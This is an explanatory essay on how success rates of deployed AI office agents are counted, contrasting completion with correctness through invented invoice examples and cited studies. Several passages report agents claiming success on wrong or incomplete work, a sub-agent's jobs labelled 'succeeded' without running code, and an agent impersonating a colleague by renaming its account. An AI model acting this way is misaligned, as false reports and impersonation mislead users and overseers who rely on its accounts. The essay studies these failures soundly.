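# Reliability evidence from field deployments of AI agents in office tasks

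## Office agents in the field and the records they leave

An office agent is an AI system that does clerical work for someone. Given a request in ordinary language, it reads and sends email, edits documents and spreadsheets, fills in forms and updates company databases. Organisations that use these agents often report how many tasks the agents complete, and the figures tend to be high. The value of these figures depends on what was counted and whether anyone checked the results. Judging their value requires knowing what happens while an agent works and what records it leaves.

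*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that a bank's agent, unlike a chatbot, can call on other programs and so change things in the world. If an agent misreads an invoice, it puts a wrong entry in the accounts, where a chatbot would only give somebody a wrong answer. The paper lists agents already in use, including a group at the Singaporean bank DBS that drafts corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. That figure measures how widely the agents are used but not how many of their drafts were right.

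*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, uses the term "office agent" only for systems that make and edit documents, spreadsheets and presentations. A wider definition that includes work with mailboxes and business records is more useful here, because a mistake in a sent email, unlike one in a draft, can't wait for correction.

### What happens in a run

An office agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a mailbox by itself, so the software around it, which engineers call the *harness*, does that. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model receives, which tools it may call, where information is kept and when the work may stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four parts that software must have to count as a harness: a loop, an interface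 to tools, a way to manage what goes into the model's limited working text, and controls such as limits and checks.

An *agent* is the model and the harness together. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states that a test of an agent tests both. Two firms that use the same model in different harnesses therefore have different agents, and one firm's success rate does not necessarily apply to the other.

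A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to the point where it stops. The harness gives the model the request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with a *tool call*, a single action for another program to perform, such as looking up a supplier or sending an email. The harness passes the call on and adds the result to the text that the model sees next. This cycle may repeat a few times or a few hundred times. The harness can cut the run short when time or money runs out. Otherwise, in the usual design, the run ends when the model writes an ordinary message with no tool call, and the user reads that message.

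A program stores a *status* for each task, a label such as completed, partial or failed. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for programmers, lists a typical set: submitted, working, completed, failed, cancelled and waiting for input. The page defines "completed" as finished successfully but gives no test of success.

The meaning of such labels can change. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, defines statuses for long-running tool calls. It calls each of these calls a "task", though it is much smaller than the whole job a user has in mind. In the November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, *Tasks*, 2025), a call counted as failed if the tool's result carried an error flag, for example because the tool had hit a limit on how often it could contact another service. In the current version (Model Context Protocol, *Tasks*), such a call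 counts as completed, and "failed" covers only faults in the exchange of messages between the two programs. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, presents this as a cleaner separation of two kinds of error. It probably is for an engineer, since the error flag is still in the result. But a manager who counts only the labels would see these failures disappear after the upgrade, even if the work had not changed.

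The "cancelled" label can be misleading in a similar way. In the 2025 version, a cancelled task had to keep that label even if the work finished, so a payment marked as cancelled could have gone through.

Besides the status and the final message, a run leaves a log of its events and an *end state*, which is what the files, mailboxes and databases contain afterwards. Logs vary considerably in what they preserve. In Anthropic's example of the difference between the final message and the end state, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

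### Field deployments and benchmarks

In a *field deployment*, an agent works for real users on live systems, doing tasks that nobody designed as tests. A pilot with forty employees and their actual mailboxes qualifies, but an agent that processes made-up invoices in a copy of the ledger is still in a trial, however realistic the copy. A deployment can qualify whether or not anyone checks the agent's work.

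*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a set of prepared tasks with expected outputs. The expected outputs make results easy to check. Xu and colleagues describe a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, in which a messaging task passes only if the intended message appears in the phone's message database. A program can check for the right number and text because both were chosen when the task was written.

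Nobody in an office writes down the right answer in advance. A request might be just "please deal with the attached", and the right entry depends on the contract, the firm's habits and perhaps a recent phone call. Somebody can usually work out the right answer afterwards, but that takes their time for every run.

Field deployments also differ from benchmarks in who does the work. Benchmarks of professional work test an agent acting alone, but *READY or Not* (2026) argues that organisations rarely need that and proposes measuring the person and the agent as one system. Consistent with this, 68% of the deployed agents in a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Field results therefore reflect people's corrections as well as the agent's work. If a careful clerk corrects a mediocre agent's mistakes, the final ledger can be free of errors, and the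 agent's own error rate can't be determined from it.

### One invoice, five events

In an invented example, a company receives invoice 4471 from Harrow Paper Ltd for £1,840, due in thirty days. An employee forwards it to an AI agent and asks the agent to enter it in the ledger and email the supplier a confirmation.

The agent searches the supplier list for "Harrow". The list contains Harrow Paper Ltd and Harrow Paper Supplies, a different firm that the company stopped buying from years ago. Harrow Paper Supplies comes up first, and the model uses its account number. The ledger program checks that the account exists, the amount is a number and the date is valid. All three checks pass, so it writes the entry and returns an entry number. The agent emails a confirmation to the address on the invoice, then ends with a message that it has entered invoice 4471 for £1,840 and informed the supplier.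 The harness stores the task's status as "completed". A month later the payment program sends £1,840 to the wrong firm. Harrow Paper Ltd has no reason to complain until its money is late, because it received a confirmation.

| Event | Where to look | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| The tool call returned without error | The ledger program's reply | Yes |
| The run ended | The harness's log | Yes |
| The agent said it was done | The final message | Yes |
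| The ledger holds the right entry | The ledger, next to the invoice | No: right amount, wrong supplier |
| The supplier received the correct payment | The bank statement, a month later | No: another firm has the money |

The events that went well are all facts about the process, which the software records anyway. They also overlap. When a final message ends a run, "the run ended" and "the agent said it was done" are nearly the same observation, so counting both adds little.

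Xu and colleagues distinguish an action the agent has attempted, a call the receiving program has accepted, an effect present in the target system, and an effect that someone or something has checked against the requirement. The Harrow entry reaches the third stage because it is in the ledger, even though it names the wrong supplier. A check that only looked for a new entry of £1,840 would pass it, so the check also has to compare the supplier on the invoice with the supplier in the ledger.

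The email could have gone wrong earlier. When a program sends mail through Microsoft's interface, a successful call returns the code "202 Accepted". Microsoft warns in its documentation that this code does not mean processing has finished, and that most of the steps in sending the message come after it. An agent that reports an email as sent because it received this code has evidence only that the request was accepted.

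Other runs would split the events differently:

- The connection drops just after the ledger has written a correct entry. The tool call returns an error although the entry is right, and if the agent simply tries again, the ledger holds the invoice twice. Xu and colleagues advise inspecting the current state before any retry for this reason.
- The entry is right, but the supplier has changed banks and nobody has updated its details, so the payment goes astray through no fault of the agent.
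- The entry is wrong and a clerk spots it before the payment goes out. The supplier gets its money and the agent's mistake leaves no trace in the bank statement.
- The agent finds two Harrows, writes that it cannot tell which one is meant, and stops. That may be the best thing it could have done. A harness that labels every orderly stop "completed" will give this run the same label as the bad one.

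The payment is not part of the run's end state, because the run ended a month earlier. Whether the agent should be held responsible for it depends on what the employee asked for. The example includes the payment because it is what the company cares about, and because consequences in the field often come late. Pan and colleagues mention AI agents in insurance whose mistakes come to light only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

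### Who can call a run a success

A success label can come from any of these:

- **The tool:** the program that did the work returns a success code, which in the Harrow run meant only that the ledger accepted the values.
- **The agent:** the model writes that it has finished or sets the status itself, and agents do sometimes report success on work that is wrong or incomplete.
- **The user:** the person who made the request approves the result, possibly after seeing nothing but the final message.
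- **A model acting as judge:** a second language model reads the request and some record of the run and gives a verdict, which can be no better than the record it received.
- **An independent checker:** a person or program with no part in the run compares the end state with what the request required, here by opening the ledger with the invoice alongside.

Published figures do not always separate these. Pan and colleagues asked practitioners how they evaluate deployed agents, allowing more than one answer. Of the 31 who responded, 74% named human checking, 52% a model as judge and 42% fixed rules. Human checking included checks by domain experts, operators and end users. The 74% would cover both a supervisor who reads the agent's summary and clicks "approve" and an accountant who goes back to the ledger, although only the accountant would have found the wrong Harrow.

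### Why field evidence is worth having

A table in Anthropic's guide compares the strengths and weaknesses of different ways to assess an agent. For monitoring live systems, it lists ground truth about how agents actually perform as a strength and a lack of ground truth for grading as a weakness. Both are correct, because the live ledger contains the real result but nobody has marked it right or wrong.

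In prepared tests, by contrast, every answer is marked, but the tasks may not resemble the work. The same table lists false confidence as a risk of automated tests that do not match real use. A supplier list that has grown over fifteen years may well contain several entries like the second, defunct Harrow, but a test would include one only if its author thought of it.

How much this matters in practice is partly an open question. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the science for governments, found that AI systems kept improving on standard tests while succeeding less often on realistic workplace tasks. The finding dates from October 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. A general test cannot settle whether the gap has closed for invoices in a particular accounts department, because the result also depends on the supplier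 list, the harness and the clerk.

Often no suitable benchmark exists. Of the 20 deployment teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 worked without one. Some were in regulated fields with no public data, where experts need months to collect and label the data for a test set. Others adapted the agent so heavily to each client that no common test would fit. Most of the evidence about these agents' reliability has to come from their runs, including the many that nobody has checked.

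## What a reported success rate counts

A success rate is the number of units that passed some test divided by the number of units counted. Somebody chooses the *unit*, such as a tool call, a run or a customer's request. A figure like "97% success" omits the unit, the test and both counts, and one can usually calculate several such figures from a single log.

### Three rates from one deployment

Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, reports on a field deployment of an agent that kept its memory from one conversation to the next. It did research, wrote text and code, and handled email for a single operator. The deployment lasted 23 days, and the agent operated on 19 of them. Brady published enough counts to work out three success rates:

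| What counts as a success | Successes | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool call that did not fail | 3,659 | 3,797 | 96.4% |
| A log entry labelled "success" | 383 | 494 | 77.5% |
| A log entry labelled "success" or "partial" | 480 | 494 | 97.2% |

The top and bottom rates count different units, so it is a coincidence that they are close. A log entry describes a whole cycle of work, which starts with a message, an email or a scheduled job and normally ends with a reply, so it is roughly one run. There were about eight tool calls per entry. The rate per call would be 96.4% whether the 138 failed calls fell in 138 different cycles, more than a quarter of the total, or in only a handful.

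The other two rates differ only in how they count the 97 partial entries, which changes the result by almost 20 percentage points. Brady lists the three labels separately. Whether combining them is fair depends on the work. Half a literature search may be useful, but if an agent enters an invoice in the ledger and doesn't send the supplier a confirmation, somebody has to find the omission.

The system assigned the labels itself. After each cycle, a component named the Archivist has a language model write a reflection on what worked and what failed, then turns the reflection into a structured record. Brady calls these records the system's own assessment, and acknowledges that there was no rigorous accuracy audit. The 77.5% is therefore a self-reported status. The system did at least mark 111 of its 494 cycles as less than a success, so it was not approving everything. But in one episode the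 agent looked back at five jobs it had delegated to a coding sub-agent and found that four carried the label "succeeded" although the sub-agent had only returned text and had run no code. (That is the agent's own account too.)

The three rates leave out some problems. The language model timed out 714 times, far more often than tool calls failed, and the software recovered without help. For several hours, a badly calibrated safety check also blocked everything the agent tried to send, even single-word replies. During such a block, every tool call can succeed while the operator receives nothing.

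### Tool calls and finished tasks

Tool calls are the easiest unit to count, but a task can fail even when every call succeeds, as it did in the Harrow run. In *EmailBench*, Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between call success and task success in a controlled experiment at Microsoft. They built an artificial mailbox of 65 messages, with a calendar, contacts and a to-do list, and wrote 206 requests for it. One request was to create a "Projects" folder with three subfolders and move every email that mentions a project into the matching one. Eight agents, with the same harness but different models, tried each request once.

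A language model graded every run against written criteria. For 163 of the requests, software also checked the final answer or the state of the mailbox. To pass, a run needed at least half the available score and had to meet every requirement marked critical. These are the results for the agents with the highest and lowest pass rates:

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls with no observed failure | 99.7% | 92.1% |
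| Requests with at least one call and no failed call | 94.7% | 57.8% |
| Requests passed | 33.5% (69 of 206) | 20.9% (43 of 206) |

Sonnet failed 137 requests, but only three or four of its 1,170 calls failed, so failed calls can explain very few of those failures. A call can run without error and still fetch the wrong emails, apply an incomplete filter or do only part of the job. In one run, an agent had to sort an inbox into three new folders in a fixed order. It made 29 calls, created the three folders twice, and was still fetching messages when it reached the limit of 15 rounds. All six software checks passed, but the run failed because the grading model judged it incomplete.

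The rate per call also leaves out requests that fail without any tool call, so an agent that often fails this way can still score well. GPT-5 had 71 such failures, and none of them affected its rate.

The models are old by now and newer ones would probably do better, so the 33.5% is not an estimate of how often office agents succeed today. The test also had faults. Some requests needed tools that the agents lacked, 30 named a user other than the mailbox's owner, and emails that an agent had moved could still appear in their old place when it looked again. When Singh and colleagues left out 54 requests with known access problems, Sonnet's pass rate fell to 28.3%, so those requests had not lowered the overall rate. They had no human experts check the grading. But even if the grader had been wrong about half of Sonnet's failures, the true pass rate would be about 67%, still more than 30 points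 below the rate per call.

A second benchmark, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Its agents made nearly all their tool calls to ServiceNow, a program that companies use to manage internal requests. They ran into errors at comparable rates in successful and failed tasks, because they generally recovered from a failed call. The error rate therefore gave little indication of whether a task had succeeded.

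Some commercial dashboards report the outcomes of runs separately from the success of tools. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building company agents, has a chart for each, as Microsoft's *Analyze autonomous agents* explains. A manager can still confuse the two by copying a number from the wrong chart into a report.

### Retries and rescues

A user's request may take more than one run. To measure how much energy agents use, Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, define a *goal* as one thing a user asks for and an *attempt* as one try at it. In their example, an agent fails twice on a reasoning problem and returns an answer on its third attempt. The completion rate is one out of three if attempts are counted, but one out of one if goals are counted.

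In experiments by Panigrahy and colleagues, the agent tried again only after a technical failure, such as a timeout or an unreadable reply. It did not retry after a wrong answer, because the check came afterwards and the agent never saw the result. Retrying after technical failures raises the completion rate, but it doesn't catch wrong answers. The researchers therefore count completed goals and successful goals separately. In one test of tool use, the model Granite 8B completed every goal but passed none of the checks.

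People also finish work that a run has failed to complete. Suppose an accounts department gives its agent 100 invoices in a month. The agent enters 80 on the first run. The harness automatically retries the other 20, and 12 go through. A clerk enters five of the remaining eight by hand, and the other three never reach the ledger.

| What the department reports | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
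| Runs that completed | 92 of 120 | 76.7% |
| Invoices completed on the first run | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Invoices completed by the agent | 92 of 100 | 92% |
| Invoices in the ledger at the end of the month | 97 of 100 | 97% |

Any of these could appear in a report as "the success rate", but none of them measures whether the entries are right, and the last one includes the clerk's work.

Microsoft's *agent business value metrics reference* partly addresses this problem with the "touchless rate", the share of transactions that an agent completes with no human intervention. In the example, the rate is 92% because the harness did the retrying. It would be 80% if a clerk had to restart the agent each time. The measure works only if somebody records the help. If a clerk notices the wrong Harrow in the ledger and corrects it without recording the correction, the transaction still counts as touchless.

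### Endings that are neither success nor failure

A run that correctly stops before the work is done may be counted as a failure. *RecSys Factory* (2026) gives field data from a platform for engineers who build recommendation systems. This is not office work, but the counting problem is the same. Over 78 days the platform ran 1,624 commands, and 78.6% succeeded. About 83 of the others were checks that correctly reported that data had not arrived yet. Counting these checks as successes raises the rate to 83.7%, while leaving them out of the calculation gives 82.8%.

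Each of the three figures is defensible if the reader knows which one is being reported. *RecSys Factory* compares its adjusted error rate of 16.3% with a 42% rate reported for another system, AI Scientist v2, and calls the comparison like-for-like. That is true only if both systems counted the same unit, and *RecSys Factory* counts single commands, which are very small units. The platform's rate also mostly reflects one person's work, because one of its two main users issued 1,425 of the commands.

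For agents that talk to people, Copilot Studio reports a "resolution rate", the share of engaged sessions that end as resolved. An engaged session is, roughly, one in which the user gets past the greeting and asks for something. According to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, a resolved session may be "confirmed", where the user agrees that it was a success, or "implied", where the user gives no such confirmation. For agents that use generative AI to plan their steps, a session counts as implied success if it times out while no plan is waiting for the user's input. A session in which an employee reads a wrong answer, gives up and phones a colleague could easily be counted as an implied success.

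The same rate can also understate how well an agent performs. If a company requires any transfer above $25,000 to go to a person, an agent that follows the rule lowers its resolution rate, because the session counts as escalated. Microsoft gives managers a breakdown of confirmed and implied resolutions, and of planned and unplanned escalations. Anyone who quotes a resolution rate from Copilot Studio could include this breakdown.

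GitHub, the code-hosting company, uses a stricter test for its automated workflows. It counts an output as "accepted" if it was kept, merged or completed, "rejected" if somebody undid or closed it, and "pending" if the outcome is still undecided. This is closer to the final outcome than a label set when the run stops. But the rate depends on when it is calculated, and people also keep outputs that are wrong, such as the Harrow entry, which would have counted as accepted for a month.

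### What gets into the denominator

A success rate covers only recorded runs. Microsoft's *Analytics overview* explains that Copilot Studio leaves out anything a developer does in the test panel, which is sensible because practice runs are not real work. It also leaves out runs that never started. An agent that works without a user needs a trigger, such as the arrival of an email, and if the trigger fails, no session begins. If ten invoices never reach the agent, they go unpaid without lowering its success rate.

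Other logs mix tests with real work. Brady was still developing Springdrift during the 23 days, adjusting the thresholds of its safety checks and trying different model providers. The published totals don't separate this activity from the operator's ordinary requests.

The effect can be enormous, as a case study by Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, makes plain. In their system several agents share the work. An agent that thinks it has finished a task cannot close the task itself. It submits a claim, and a separate verifier, which can read the work but not change it, decides whether to accept. The verifier applies eleven conditions. For example, the evidence must reach a minimum standard, the task must have a clear owner, and no known obstacle may be left open. If any condition fails, the system withholds the claim.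 Each decision adds a row to a log:

| Rows | Total | Success | Blocked | Failed | No outcome recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 17 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic, session or other non-production | 1,784 | 1,782 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 1,801 | 1,791 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The headline success rate is 99.5%, or 1,791 of 1,800. This excludes one row with no outcome, but including it only changes the rate to 99.44%. More importantly, 99% of the rows came from tests, drills and similar activity rather than production, and nearly all of those passed. All eight blocked claims came from the 17 production rows.

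The production figure of 9 out of 17, or 53%, is not a sound replacement for 99.5%, because 17 rows are too few for a reliable rate and a blocked claim may mean that the verifier worked correctly. The rows also count verification attempts rather than tasks. If the verifier blocks a claim and the agent repairs the work and then passes, the task has one blocked row and one success, although it ended well. A task that never reaches the verifier has no row. Only 11 of the 69 production tasks in the records had a verification row. Four tasks were marked as completed, and all four had been through the verifier. Some of the others may not have been ready for checking.

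The 1,801 rows are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent rows would be, because 1,762 of them came from a single burst of reporting activity. If that burst consisted of similar checks under similar conditions, its rows could have succeeded for the same reason, and only 39 rows came from outside it. A standard calculation would put the margin of error on the 99.5% success rate at about a third of a percentage point, but it assumes that the rows are independent.

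Nguyen and Tran could not calculate a task success rate because they had neither a match between the verification log and the task list nor a rule for which tasks were ready for completion. Their results list the rate as "not computable."

To its credit, the paper says all this itself. Its abstract gives the 99.5% and immediately warns that it is not a "task-completion, production-reliability, or benchmark-success rate". The abstract also gives the number of production events and the size of the single burst; readers could not have discovered the 17 from the percentage alone. The paper includes a table of claims it does not make, and it discards as invalid an earlier ratio that combined mismatched records.

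A second, experimental checker ran alongside the verifier but could not block anything. Its agreement rate was 98.58% over the 1,548 cases with a comparable final outcome, but only two of its 518 flags for blocked or risky cases were right. High agreement is easy to reach when almost every case passes, so the checker remained advisory.

### Questions to ask of a published rate

Suppose a supplier advertises an invoice agent with "98% success". A buyer could ask:

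- **What is one unit?** If the answer is a tool call or a verification event, ask for the figure per invoice. If the supplier can't produce it, the 98% does not answer the buyer's question.
- **What are the two numbers behind the percentage?** With the raw counts, a buyer can move the partial or waiting cases and see how far the rate shifts.
- **Where did the units come from?** Ten thousand invoices from one customer in one week are weaker evidence than the total suggests. Practice runs and demonstrations should have a separate line.
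- **What did an invoice have to do to count as a success, and who decided?** "The run ended", "the agent marked it complete", "nobody complained" and "an accountant compared it with the ledger" could all produce 98%.
- **What happened to the awkward cases?** These include partial entries, cancelled runs, invoices that the agent rightly passed to a person, and invoices still waiting for an answer.
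- **How much help did the agent have?** The supplier should be able to say how many invoices needed a second run and how many a person finished or corrected.
- **Which invoices are missing?** The buyer can compare the number that arrived in the mailbox with the number in the supplier's denominator. This takes a few minutes and needs no access to the agent's logs.

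## Running to completion versus being correct

A company that deploys an agent wants to know whether the agent can do the job in its systems at all, and whether the work is correct. Even when the right units are counted, a completion rate, the share of runs whose status is "completed", is mostly evidence of whether the agent can do the job at all.

### Feasibility and correctness

*Operational feasibility* means that an organisation can connect an agent to its systems, authorise it there and run it to completion on real work at a tolerable cost. Health researchers use "feasibility" in much the same way. *Pilot and feasibility studies*, a paper on research terminology, defines a feasibility study as one that examines whether something can be done, whether to proceed with it and how. A small drug trial can show that patients will sign up and take the pills without showing that the drug works.

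*Correctness* means that the end state is what the request required, with nothing else wrongly changed. The second condition matters for agents that can write to shared systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Even if it had found the code, the end state would have been wrong because the company's user directory now contained a false name.

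Wang and colleagues use "task completion" to mean reaching the required outcome. This is close to correctness as defined here and quite different from a "completed" status, so comparing published completion rates requires checking which meaning applies.

### From "finished" to "reliable"

People often draw this inference from a high completion rate:

1. The agent finished most of its runs.
2. A finished run is a correct one.
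3. So the agent is reliable.

Premise 2 is rarely written down. It slips in when somebody puts a completion rate under the heading "reliability". A little algebra makes it visible. Let *c* be the share of runs that completed, *q* the share of completed runs that are correct (the *claim precision*), and *r* the share of the other runs that are correct anyway. Then:

correctness rate = *c* × *q* + (1 − *c*) × *r*

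A completion rate of 97% means that 97% of runs finished, but it doesn't measure how many runs were correct. If every finished run is correct, at least 97% of all runs are correct. If only 60% of finished runs are correct and none of the unfinished ones are, 58% of all runs are correct. Treating the completion rate as a measure of correctness assumes that every finished run is correct.

Suppose an agent files every invoice under the wrong account, putting printer paper under travel and train tickets under stationery. The ledger program accepts every entry because the amounts, dates and suppliers are right and the accounts all exist. The books balance and match the bank statement. The agent never raises an error, so its completion rate is 100% and its correctness rate is zero. Ten thousand more runs would not expose the problem, which is discovered when someone asks why the travel budget has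 been used up.

An agent can complete an accounting entry but choose the wrong account. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) tested 12 models on 118 cryptocurrency transactions from seven organisations. It was a controlled test using real ledgers. The models received the evidence for each transaction and were asked for the entry the organisation had posted, typically choosing from 569 accounts. Taking each model's best of three attempts, the amounts matched the ledger 97.8% of the time, but the account that mattered most was right only 56.3% of the time. Most of the wrong entries were valid and balanced.

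The answer key was the organisation's own unaudited postings, so some of the "wrong" accounts may be defensible, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain. Khattab and colleagues also tested their checks by replacing every amount in the correct entries with 999.99. The entries still balanced, since both sides were equally wrong, and they passed every check except the one that relied on a judgement of the accounting itself.

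Ordinary bookkeeping is hard for current models too. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 160 month-end tasks that accountants wrote for invented companies, including posting bills and invoices. In July 2026, the best model met 58.6% of the grading criteria on data entry. Across all the tasks, no model was fully correct in all eight attempts more than 2.6% of the time.

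A completion rate can miss most of these mistakes. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a controlled test of agents that operate programs through the screen, one system failed 125 tasks. In 111 of them, it reported success even though the end state was wrong, an error called a *false success*. Only the other 14 failures would have lowered its completion rate. *DevicesWorld* (2026), another benchmark, found that agents often confirmed only that a file existed or a command had returned successfully, without checking the contents.

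A check can also fail work that many accountants would accept. Of the 1,917 attempts that earned a perfect accounting score from Khattab and colleagues, 92 failed a structural check. An attempt could fail this check by combining two postings into one with the same net amount.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) report a less clear-cut case in *APIFlow-Bench*, a test from the software company Postman in which agents work through chains of up to 20 linked jobs on simulated web services. They examined 219 failed runs on the longest chains, after excluding two groups in which many chains were ones no model could pass. In 169 of the runs (77%), the data in the simulated system ended up correct and only the answer handed back was faulty. Those runs would have been good enough for a clerk who wanted a record corrected, but not for one who wanted a figure to pass on. Two of the simulated settings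 produced 167 of the 169 cases, so the 77% may reflect those settings more than agents in general.

So *r* is not always zero. When it is small, the correctness rate can be far below the completion rate but not much above it.

### GraphFlow: three clinics and one order

*GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) reports a year-long field deployment with thousands of runs and a high completion rate. The GraphFlow software, made by the company MedFlow, runs office processes from diagrams. Somebody draws the steps, and the software carries them out, waits where it has to and logs what happens. An AI agent can select a diagram or propose changes to one, but it chooses the next step only if the diagram includes a step for that choice.

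The pilot ran from January to December 2025 at three clinics, which the paper identifies by Greek letters. Each enrolled patient had exactly one run:

| Clinic | Active | Completed | Errors | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α, telemedicine | January to December | 6,914 | 73 | 98.96% |
| β, family medicine | October to December | 102 | 0 | 100% |
| γ, one site of a large organisation | October to December | 1,457 | 182 | 88.90% |
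| All | | 8,473 | 255 | 97.08% |

A run counted as completed if the call that created the first test order succeeded, regardless of what happened in later steps. Morris and colleagues reconstruct the process in an appendix as nine steps for testing older patients' memory and thinking. The software orders a screening test in the clinic's health record system, texts the patient and waits for the result. If a clinician then recommends more testing, the software places a second order, staff supervise a longer assessment, and the patient may get an order for a care plan. A run would therefore still count as completed if the patient ignored the text message.

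Even for that first step, the reconstruction checks only that the order is not empty. This would catch a call that returned nothing, but not an order attached to a duplicate record of the same patient or to a patient who should not have been on the list.

The reconstructed diagram has lanes for the patient, staff, the clinician, MedFlow's software and the health record system, but none for AI. Judging by the diagram, the 97.08% figure is for conventional software placing orders on a schedule. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about decisions made by a language model, although the paper presents it as part of a case about AI agents.

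The pooled rate also depends on which clinics supplied the runs. Clinic α supplied 80% of them, while clinic γ supplied 19% of the runs and 71% of the errors. If β and γ had kept up their autumn pace and error rates for the whole year, the pooled rate would have been about 94.3%, with no change to the software. Averaging the three clinics' rates with equal weight gives 96.0%. Clinic β's perfect record means little, because a clinic with α's error rate would have no errors in 102 runs about a third of the time.

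Morris and colleagues conclude from the pilot that running real clinical processes from diagrams is practical, that the logs help to locate failures, and that failures tend to come from outside systems and organisational constraints. The data support the first conclusion reasonably well. They also give some support to the second, since the log showed causes of errors such as clinicians lacking permission to order tests in a particular department, or duplicated or deleted patient records.

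The third conclusion does not follow. The paper counted only calls to outside systems, so every failure it counted had to occur in one of those calls. It also reports that no failure was attributed to a faulty diagram. But a faulty diagram that ordered the wrong test for every patient would have produced no errors as long as the health record system accepted the orders.

The paper discloses most of these limits. It warns readers not to assume that later steps succeeded at the same rate, and it describes the result as covering one connection to an outside system, not the whole clinical process. It also states that the pilot used an early prototype without the mathematical verification that the rest of the paper proposes. But the abstract gives the 97.08% completion rate without defining completion.

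That proposed verification draws on an old distinction in computer science between finishing and being right. The paper's main theorem concerns *partial correctness*: if the inputs meet the stated conditions and the program finishes, then the result meets its specification. Whether the program finishes needs a separate proof. A completion rate has the opposite gap, since it shows that runs finished but not whether their results met any specification. The theorem's value also depends on the specification. If somebody writes "the order is not empty" where they meant "the right test for the right patient", the software can meet the specification and still order the wrong test.

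### How errors add up over several steps

Morris and colleagues use the 97.08% to estimate how likely every call in a longer process is to succeed. If each call succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* calls succeed with probability *p*^*k*. At 97.08% per call, that is 86% for five calls and 74% for ten.

The calculation assumes that every call has the same success rate and that failures are *independent*, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The pilot gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. A clinician who lacks permission to place the first order probably can't place the second either. If the same patients' calls always failed together, all ten calls would succeed 97.08% of the time, the same rate as for a single call. If no two calls failed for the same patient, the figure would be 70.8%. The estimate of 74% is therefore near the bottom of the possible range.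 The paper mistakenly calls it an "illustrative upper bound", though it includes the caveat in the same paragraph that real rates could be better or worse.

The 74% estimate also doesn't describe any of the clinics. Applied to each clinic separately, the formula gives 90% for α and 31% for γ. The average across all three, weighted by number of runs, is 79%. A manager at γ who relied on the pooled estimate would be badly misled. The formula also assumes that later calls succeed as often as the first, which nobody measured.

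Wan and colleagues' benchmark includes the same jobs both singly and in chains, which let them test the independence assumption directly. Multiplying the success rates of the single jobs gave a predicted pass rate of 41.4% for the 20-job chains, but the agents passed 74.4%, again leaving out the two troublesome groups. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked only the last job and the earlier ones it depended on. The researchers also attribute the gap to correlated success, since a model that passes the early jobs in a particular setting tends to pass the later ones too.

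Dependence between steps can also make an agent less reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models became less accurate per step as a task went on, partly because they made more mistakes when their input contained their own earlier ones. Letting models reason at length before answering reduced this effect. An office agent that misreads a supplier's name early in a run may likewise carry the error into each later entry.

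Researchers have also argued over whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that it does, in which case success rates would fall exponentially with task length: an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. He withdrew this hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis found that the failure rate fell as tasks went on for every model examined.

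That finding is now in doubt as well. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of success against task length cannot show whether risk falls as a task proceeds, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose each patient at the clinics needs ten calls, and each clinic's error rate stays fixed. Runs at γ fail early, so the surviving runs come increasingly from α, and the pooled error rate drops from 2.9% on the first call to 1.8% on the tenth even though no clinic has improved.

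Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. When Zhao applied this method to existing test data, the risk of failure appeared to rise within a task for five leading models, but this result depended on assumptions that Zhao could not test with the data. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps is still a reasonable way to see why long processes are fragile, but it is a poor way to forecast results for a particular office. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls it "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

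### MADP: automation and accuracy side by side

*MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) reports both an automation rate and an accuracy rate for a system that reads invoices. It sorts documents by supplier, splits up batches, converts each page to structured text and has a language model extract the required fields. A final component checks, for example, that the subtotal and tax add up to the total. If a document fails a check or the system's confidence is low, a person reviews it. The system also uses people's corrections to revise its instructions to the model.

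| Figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 97.0% | Documents that stayed in the pipeline | 926 of 955 real documents |
| 92.5% | All required fields right, software alone | 100-document subset |
| 98.5% | All required fields right, with human corrections | The same subset |

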